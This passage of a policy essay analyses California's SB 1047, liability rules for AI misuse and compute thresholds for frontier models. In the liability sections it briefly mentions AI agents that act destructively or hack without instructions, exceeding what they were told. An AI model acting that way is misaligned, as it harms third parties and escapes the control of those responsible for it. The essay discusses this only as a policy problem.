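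The plan also gave companies a reason to write vague protocols, because a promise to run "appropriate tests" is hard to break and the state could not have challenged it as too weak. Anthropic accepted part of this criticism in its second letter, where it wrote that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak practices and risk only public disapproval. It therefore wanted liability or another hard incentive as well.

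### What the August amendments changed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August, and the Legislature passed it at the end of the month. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that passed.

| Anthropic's request in July | The text that passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or imminent danger | Fines on developers for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders for any breach, even without harm | Partly met |
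| Count the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Quality is relevant but not conclusive; "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone, but an existing state agency issues guidance and binding audit rules | Partly met |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Redacted version public; attorney general may read the full one | Mostly met |
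| Remove references to perjury | A signed statement replaces the sworn certificate | Met |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Rules gone | Met |
| Demand less precise test plans before training | Developer records repeatable details when it tests, before release | Mostly met |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | New above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Partly met |
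| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Not met |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Checks kept | Not met |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and leave out contractors | Broad protection kept, contractors included | Not met |

The legislature restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that lied about its protocol even if no harm had occurred. The final text let the state seek a court order against such a company, but allowed a fine only if the lie caused harm or created an imminent threat.

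In other respects, the bill became stricter. Yearly audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had noted that the earlier version did not make clear how it would affect companies that used models only in-house. The final text applied the rules to any use, including in-house use, other than training, evaluation and legal compliance. It also dropped the July text's requirement that the attorney general show harm or an imminent threat to seek a court order.

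On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the earlier text. Anthropic believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain. The main benefits it saw were that the bill would require every large developer to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, and would give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. It noted that some companies still had no protocol and that nothing stopped others from misleading the public about theirs.

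Anthropic still worried about court orders issued before any harm occurred, and about auditors having to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. It thought the burdens would probably be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. Anthropic did not quite endorse the bill, but it had changed its position after the legislature changed the clauses Anthropic disliked, as one would expect if its July objections were sincere.

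The letter also forecast that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules could make more sense in perhaps two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules. Another commenter on the LessWrong critique had raised this problem in July, arguing that a government needs years to build a competent agency and so should start before it knows exactly what to require. Anthropic proposed adopting flexible rules at once and stricter ones later. But abolishing the Frontier Model Division also removed an office where the state could have built up expertise in the meantime.

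### Objections to the bill and objections to state law

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter of opposition on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would help the United States keep its advantage over rivals such as China (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision.

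By then, both companies could have seen the amendments, which changed Anthropic's assessment. No amendment could have satisfied OpenAI if its real objection was to a state legislating at all. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress to require licences, a much more intrusive rule. That request is compatible with opposing a state law, but Congress had not passed a licensing law. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's stance.

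A single national law has advantages, because companies would not have to follow different rules in each state and federal agencies know more about weapons and national security. Anthropic agreed that such risks might in theory be best handled federally, but did not expect Congress to act in time. If Congress never acts, insisting on a federal law has the same effect as opposing any law. SB 1047 also would not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's guidance to be consistent with that of the federal AI Safety Institute.

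According to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*, Google and Meta had a different general objection, that lawmakers should target the people who use AI to cause harm, not its developers. The bill did target developers, and no change to its clauses would have satisfied the two companies, because a safety plan is a duty on the developer. Prosecuting attackers also would not address a model that acts destructively without being told to.

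Anthropic was right that the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred, but "prescriptive" was too strong a word for guidance that companies only had to consider. The California Chamber of Commerce was right that an exemption for safe models in an earlier draft of the bill required developers to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when they had nothing to test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the Chamber's arguments at length, removed the exemption in June.

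The bill required only reasonable safeguards against critical harms, so the Chamber was wrong to suggest that developers would have to foresee and block any harmful use. The Chamber's warning of criminal liability had a narrow basis, because the perjury clause applied to false certificates and not to accidents. The Chamber also exaggerated the threat to start-ups, since a company that spent less than $100 million training its own model was exempt. A start-up could still have suffered indirectly if the bill had discouraged larger companies from releasing open models that the start-up wanted to use.

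Developers of open models had better grounds for concern. Some feared that they would have to build a kill switch into models that other people had downloaded. The committee said in June that the shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, but the legislature did not state this clearly for original models until August. The original developer would also remain responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had trained it with 3 × 10^25 further operations, although fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples can change a model's behaviour. The committee itself doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of modifications.

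OpenAI's warning about talent was a prediction, which the bill's text alone cannot confirm or refute. But the bill did not define a developer by the location of its offices, so a company that left California and kept selling its models there would very likely still have been subject to the law.

Wiener also simplified matters when he called the bill a "light touch" measure that codified commitments the largest companies had already made, in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Many had promised to publish safety frameworks and test their models, but they had not agreed to let the state sue them if their precautions were inadequate.

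### Passage and veto

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, wrote in late August that California should probably pass the bill, though he said it was a tough call. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also supported it. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, signed an open letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. Some were contradicting their employers, which makes it harder to attribute their support to commercial interest. But the signatories chose to take part, so the letter does not show what most employees thought.

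Both houses passed the bill by roughly three votes to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and accepted that California might have to legislate alone if Congress did not. He did not adopt the companies' broadest objections. He then convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts in its analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

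## Strict liability or reasonable care for misuse by others: the debate from 2024

Newsom's veto ended a bill that would have required courts to weigh a developer's safety plan when judging whether it had taken reasonable care. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could still sue under ordinary tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them. But courts had not settled how that law applies when a user commits a crime with a developer's model. Anthropic had proposed liability as an alternative to most penalties imposed before harm occurs, so the strength of that alternative depends partly on how courts resolve this question.

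### Negligence and the user's crime

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer had a duty to take care, that it took too little, and that this caused a foreseeable harm. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*.

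Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. In the hospital example, the $5 million safeguards prevent $15 million in expected harm, so a developer that omits them is negligent. Upgrading to the $20 million safeguards costs another $15 million and prevents only $1 million more in expected harm, so a careful developer can decline the upgrade.

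Under strict liability, the hospitals would still have to prove that the model caused the damage, but not that any safeguard was missing.

Foreseeability matters most in a negligence case. A developer whose own tests had shown that the model could break into networks would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. This might tempt developers to test less, although a court can also consider what a careful company would have discovered.

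The attacker's decision can also prevent a claim against the developer, because courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as an *intervening cause*, which ends the responsibility of people who merely made the crime possible. They are less likely to do so if the defendant should have guarded against that crime, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock after several burglaries. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, warns that developers may escape liability for this reason and that their legal duty to secure their models is unclear. The victims would then have a claim only against the attacker, who probably could not pay.

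### Laptops and models

The Hand formula helps explain Anthropic's comparison between a developer and a laptop maker. A laptop maker has no affordable precaution that would prevent much harm, because a laptop cannot distinguish a terrorist's spreadsheet from an accountant's. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor conversations, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Unlike an ordinary laptop, the model may also give an attacker expertise he lacks.

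The difference is smaller when a request looks innocent. An attacker can split a plan into questions that a chemistry student might ask, and a model that refused them all would be little use to students. The burden of a safeguard therefore includes the help that honest users lose.

Developers have less control over the misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests and the developer cannot close their accounts. After release, the developer has hardly more control over misuse than a laptop maker does. But before release, the developer can test the model with the safeguards removed and decide whether to publish it, and a court could examine that decision under the Hand formula.

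### The case against strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer of a general-purpose model would have to pay for the harm from its many uses, but it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a model produces $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer keeps $3 billion as profit, and criminals are expected to cause $4 billion of damage with it. Society would gain $6 billion on balance, but the developer would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would not have to pay for the damage if it had taken reasonable care, so it would release the model.

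The comparison can also favour strict liability. If the total benefit were only $3.5 billion, releasing the model would leave society $500 million worse off, but a careful developer would still release it under negligence. The better rule depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer, which courts and legislatures can only estimate.

Someone other than the developer may also be better placed to prevent the harm. The hospitals might have stopped the attack by installing a security update for $100,000, and they have less reason to do so if the developer always pays. The usual solution is to reduce the damages when victims have been careless.

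Liability is harder to settle for businesses that *deploy* a model, by building it into their own products or operations, because they choose what the model can access. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would apply product liability to AI. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. Victims would then be more likely to be paid, but the deployer would have less reason to be careful.

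Strict liability would be hardest on open-weight developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, published a model state bill that July. It would make an open-weight developer strictly liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that other people had modified. The developer could not monitor those people or charge them for the risk. It might stop publishing its weights, and users might switch to models from foreign developers that American victims could not easily sue.

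The bill's supporters can reply that a developer unwilling to bear this risk is leaving strangers to bear it. The bill also covers only catastrophic harm, so an open-weight developer would not have to pay for every fraud or minor break-in. But claims for catastrophic harm would be large, which makes it more likely that the developer could not pay them.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for strict liability since early 2024. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can create large risks despite precautions.

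To prove negligence, a victim must identify something the company should have done. This is difficult when experts do not know how to make a model safe. If Pachocki is right that no laboratory has solved alignment or monitoring well enough, a company could use every known method and still impose a serious risk on the public. A jury would also have to decide, for example, whether three weeks of testing was enough for a model unlike any before it. Under strict liability, the company decides how much testing is enough and pays for the harm if it is wrong.

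The dynamite comparison fits a model that acts destructively by itself better than it fits misuse, because a blaster sets off his own explosion. A closer comparison for misuse is *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), in which thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's supreme court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable despite the crime, because an explosion was exactly the danger that storing explosives created. Another court might not extend this reasoning to AI, and might doubt that AI is an uncommon activity, since a great many people use frontier models even though few companies train them.

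Strict liability would also leave courts with the difficult question of whether the AI model made a difference. Without it, the attacker might still have broken into the hospitals using another company's model or ordinary hacking tools. The institute's model bill would let victims recover the full amount from any frontier developer involved in building the AI model, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. This would protect victims from disputes among developers, but it would not settle causation.

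### Liability proposals in Washington, 2026

Officials and legislators disagreed on the same points in 2026. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework from that year that would not hold developers responsible for misuse by third parties. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought existing liability law would work better than new rules.

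Legal experts doubted that existing law was strong enough. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts without instructions. Weil warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that perhaps nobody would be liable under current law. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law was unsettled on whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

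Two proposals that autumn set different standards. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill under which developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc writes that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities. The bill is therefore close to a negligence rule, since a developer that had set such limits could defend itself.

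On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (news release, Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan presented the draft as a remedy for harm caused by AI agents. It therefore applies more clearly to an agent that exceeds its instructions than to one that a criminal directs.

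After winning both chambers of Congress in November, Democrats were preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). European legislators were divided over whether to revive AI liability rules. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The comparison is imperfect for misuse because an exploding charger is defective, while a model that helps a criminal may be working as designed.

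### When the company cannot pay

The judgment-proof problem (Shavell 1986) affects the two standards differently. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so reasonable care under the Hand formula requires it. But the company has only $100 billion to lose.

| | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it, before its price | Saving | Takes the $200 million precaution? |
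|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | It should |
| Company under strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| Company under negligence | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | No |

Under strict liability, the precaution halves the chance that the company will lose its $100 billion. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability altogether, which saves it twice as much. Neither saving covers the cost of the precaution, so the company skips it under both rules.

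Under strict liability, the company would take the precaution only if it had more than $400 billion to lose, whereas under negligence the threshold would be $200 billion. A company with $300 billion would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. For a disaster this large, strict liability can produce less care than negligence, even though it sounds tougher.

This advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. Half of the original risk would remain even with the precaution. If a court made a careless company pay only for the disasters the precaution would have prevented, the company would save $50 million under negligence as well. The company would also save less if it expected a court to mistake careful conduct for carelessness.

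The result depends on the probabilities too. If the disaster were ten times as likely, both with and without the precaution, the precaution would save the company $500 million under strict liability, and the company would take it. The calculation omits other reasons executives have to prevent a disaster, such as conscience and concern for their own lives. But these reasons exist without any liability law, so they do not make liability a better substitute for regulation.

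In Noema, Weil illustrates the problem by imagining an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed what any plausible insurance policy would cover, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll was even higher.

### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil concludes that strict liability is not enough. Weil proposes that when a smaller, related accident occurs, courts charge companies for the risk of a disaster whose damages they could not pay. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

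Suppose that the same company also faces a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident, and that the $200 million precaution would halve this risk as well. The company could not pay $900 billion of the trillion-dollar loss, so without the precaution, the expected harm it could not pay for is $900 million. To charge the company for that harm through the smaller accident, a court would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages, because that accident has only a 1 per cent chance of happening.

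The company would then expect to pay $910 million for smaller accidents without the precaution and $455 million with it. That difference of $455 million, plus the $50 million saving from the table, comes to $505 million. This is more than the precaution's $200 million cost, so the company would take it. Punitive damages can thus restore the incentive to take the precaution, even though the company could never pay for the disaster.

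But this works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If the chance of one were 0.5 per cent, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the company does not have. For a disaster that comes without warning, such as a pandemic from the first successful misuse, there may be no earlier lawsuit.

A company might also prevent the small accidents and ignore the disaster. In the example, a $50 million measure that stopped only the small accidents would save the company $910 million but leave the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent. Weil acknowledged this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. He answered that the size of the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

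A court would need evidence to measure that connection. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide whether the company was careful, but Weil's formula would require it to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. That may be harder than judging safety tests the company has already run.

Existing law is a further obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in American law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 90 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise such awards and give companies clear notice, but courts might still reject them.

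Weil wrote that most objections to his proposals came from people who doubted that AI poses catastrophic risks or that the proposals could become law. Some scholars who take the risks seriously also disagree with him. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung wanted tort law to fill gaps until governments adopted regulation. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central policy problem, the risk that frontier systems create for others. In principle it does, because it makes the developer's costs match the harm. In the trillion-dollar example, however, they match only if courts can calculate and enforce the punitive award.

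### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance could make more money available for victims, but a company that could not pay for all the harm has little reason to buy it. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem*, $70,000 of a $100,000 policy covers damages that the insured person could not have paid anyway, so seven-tenths of the premium buys him nothing. For the company with $100 billion, the proportion is nine-tenths. Full cover for the trillion-dollar disaster would cost it at least $1 billion but reduce its own expected losses by only $100 million.

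A government could make insurance compulsory or instead exclude companies whose assets fall below a minimum, an approach Shavell (2005) examines. But a minimum of $1 trillion would leave frontier AI to a few of the largest technology groups. By February 2026, Weil had added to his proposal a requirement that companies carry insurance, and more of it as their models gained more dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

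Compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can observe what the company does. If the insurer can verify the $200 million precaution, it can lower the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, and the company will take the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays the same and the company has no reason to spend the money. Insurance then makes the company less careful because someone else pays for the harm, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

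*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews evidence on both sides. Some insurers have audited their customers, enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information that might help someone sue them. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. He favours a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks over a broad one for routine risks. He would also prohibit pure *captives*, insurers owned by the company they insure, because the company still bears the risk.

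Nuclear power is the main precedent. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, so the government promised up to $500 million more. Operators must now buy private insurance for each site, and if damage from an accident exceeds that insurance, they must all contribute to a common fund. After a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove carelessness. The total cover is about $16 billion, and the act limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount.

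The common fund gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. An insurer jointly owned by AI developers could have the same effect, though the liability would be split among a handful of developers rather than roughly a hundred reactors. The insurer would also need far more money. With accurate premiums and verified precautions, the company in the example would take the precaution only if it and its insurer could together pay more than $400 billion, about 25 times the nuclear total.

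The United States also never relied on insurance alone for nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors whether or not their operators are insured. Even without such a regulator, compulsory insurance would restrict AI companies before any harm occurred, because a company could not release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it, which would give the insurer part of the role of a licensing authority. A developer that rejects public approval on the grounds that nobody can judge whether a model is safe should expect insurers to struggle to price the risk for the same reason.

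### Whether liability can replace earlier rules

Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation give different answers for harms of different sizes.

| Factor | $1 billion attack on hospitals | $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer knows its model, and the hospitals know their networks | The developer knows its model, but governments may know more about weapons and attackers |
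| Can the company pay? | A large developer can | No |
| Will victims sue successfully? | Possibly, if they can trace the attack to a model | Even a successful lawsuit recovers only part of the loss |
| What does each approach cost to run? | Liability costs less, because courts act only after an attack | Supervising a few developers costs little compared with the possible harm |

For the hospital attack, most of the factors favour liability, and a developer can reasonably argue that liability should replace detailed rules. The main weakness is that victims may be unable to trace the attack, or may lose in court because the judge or jury blames only the criminal. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep records and by stating that a foreseeable crime does not end a developer's responsibility. A liability shield, such as the one proposed in Illinois's SB 3444, would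 weaken developers' incentive to prevent misuse.

For a trillion-dollar disaster, the company's inability to pay outweighs the other factors. The developer may know more than officials, but that knowledge does not help the public if the developer saves money by ignoring it. Ordinary liability therefore cannot replace rules that apply before harm occurs. Punitive damages and compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but punitive damages would require courts to price a disaster that has not happened, and compulsory insurance is itself a rule that applies before harm occurs.

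Liability can still reduce the penalties those rules need. In the example, to give the company a reason to take the precaution, a fine for omitting it would have to add $200 million to the company's expected costs without liability, but only $150 million under strict liability and $100 million under negligence. Liability also gives a company some reason to take precautions that officials have overlooked.

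## Compute thresholds, 2024 to 2026: where to draw the line

Victims can sue any developer, but a rule that applies before harm occurs has to define which models or companies it covers. Most such rules have used the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act set it at 10^25 in 2024. Most critics of SB 1047, which also used 10^26, expected that threshold to cover too many models as computing became cheaper, while Anthropic argued in December 2026 that it covers too few.

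### Why lawmakers count training operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. A company plans a large training run carefully, so it can estimate the number of operations before it starts. Calculating this number takes little work, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Few organisations can afford a large run, so a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the rental of processors for the final run.

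Training compute has also tracked ability. Models trained with more compute are better at predicting text they have not seen, and models that predict better have tended to reason and write code better too. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate how many operations its training took. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens.

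Training Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of data took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both lines. The model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about the same amount of data, took about 4 × 10^25, which is four times the European line but less than half of 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, gives nearly the same figures for both models.

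### How a fixed number goes out of date

Computing gets cheaper, so more companies can cross a fixed threshold each year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many companies kept up with the leaders. By about May 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations, including some from Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. An agency with a small staff could overlook the most dangerous models among so many.

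Developers also learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous ability may appear in models below the threshold. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) found that the best score by a small model on a public leaderboard had risen from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She also noted that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion.

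The Falcon comparison overstates the reduction in computation, because Meta trained its small model on much more data. By the estimate above, the Llama model used about a fifth of Falcon's training operations, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. But even a fivefold reduction would bring a model that once needed 4 × 10^25 operations below the European threshold.

Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She led a research laboratory at Cohere, a language model developer whose paper *The Limits of Thresholds* drew on her essay to ask policymakers for thresholds that adjust over time. She proposed giving extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep the rule up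 to date, but a company could not know before training whether its model would rank high enough. The number of covered models would also depend on how many unremarkable ones other people published, since the top 5 per cent is 10 models out of 200 but 25 out of 500.

To account for cheaper computing, SB 1047 also required a model's training to cost more than $100 million before the bill would cover it. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 3 × 10^26 by late 2026 if prices kept falling at the same rate. The cost condition would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold every year, even though efficiency gains were a reason to lower it.

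### Gaining ability without crossing the line

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 4 × 10^25 operations and training the student took 8 × 10^24. The student is below the European line if the law counts only its own training, and well above it if the law adds the teacher's. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting the teacher's training, along with failed or repeated parts of a training run, because developers could otherwise leave out much of the computation they used. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that distillation might not be enough to escape the AI Act, which also allows officials to classify a model by its abilities.

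Developers can also add ability by training a model further after its initial training, or pretraining. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later stages were so small and partly because customers often fine-tune models themselves. Later models have weakened the case for this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. A threshold that counted only pretraining would treat the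 two models as nearly the same. The AI Act and SB 53 count later training as well, but an efficient method may still add a lot of ability with little computation.

The thresholds do not count computation during use. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has more time to work on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's line. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. With a fivefold gain, the 70-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations but would still be below the European line.

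In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Biology is the clearest example, because a model that designs proteins needs far less computation than one that writes essays. Biden's order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker found that at least one model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming riskier than its predecessors, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Newsom's warning is a good reason to add rules for specialised models, but a weaker reason to leave large ones without any, since they pose dangers of their own.

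### DeepSeek and the Claude models of 2026

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding and that anyone could download. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion of them are active for any one token, so the compute estimate uses the smaller number.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
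|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Borderline | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 (2025) | Not public | Not public | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

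The figure for xAI's Grok-3 comes from Epoch AI. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, described V4-Pro as "almost on the frontier", but its estimated training compute is just under the European threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra compute needed to process long documents, either of which could put the model over the threshold. A regulator would need DeepSeek's own records to decide.

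R1 showed that a model trained with a thirtieth of 10^26 operations could come close to the leaders, but it appeared four months after o1. If new abilities always came first in the largest models, a high threshold would still give officials a warning, because they could study those abilities before smaller models caught up. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* relied on this pattern, observing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation.

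Anthropic's figures from December 2026 break that pattern. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI systems to speed up research on them. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 line alone.

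In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold. Outsiders could hardly have known this earlier, because developers keep these numbers secret from competitors. Epoch AI had to estimate many of them from test scores and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute is thus easy to measure only with access to the company's records.

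When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he acknowledged that he could not see their data.

### What a first filter can catch

Heim and Koessler reply to critics such as Hooker that a compute threshold only needs to select the models that deserve a closer look, not identify the dangerous ones. A model above the line would have to be tested, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that officials should not base high-stakes decisions directly on training compute. On this view, the less precise the measure, the lighter the duties it should trigger. The AI Act mostly fits this view, since a company whose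 model crosses 10^25 must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

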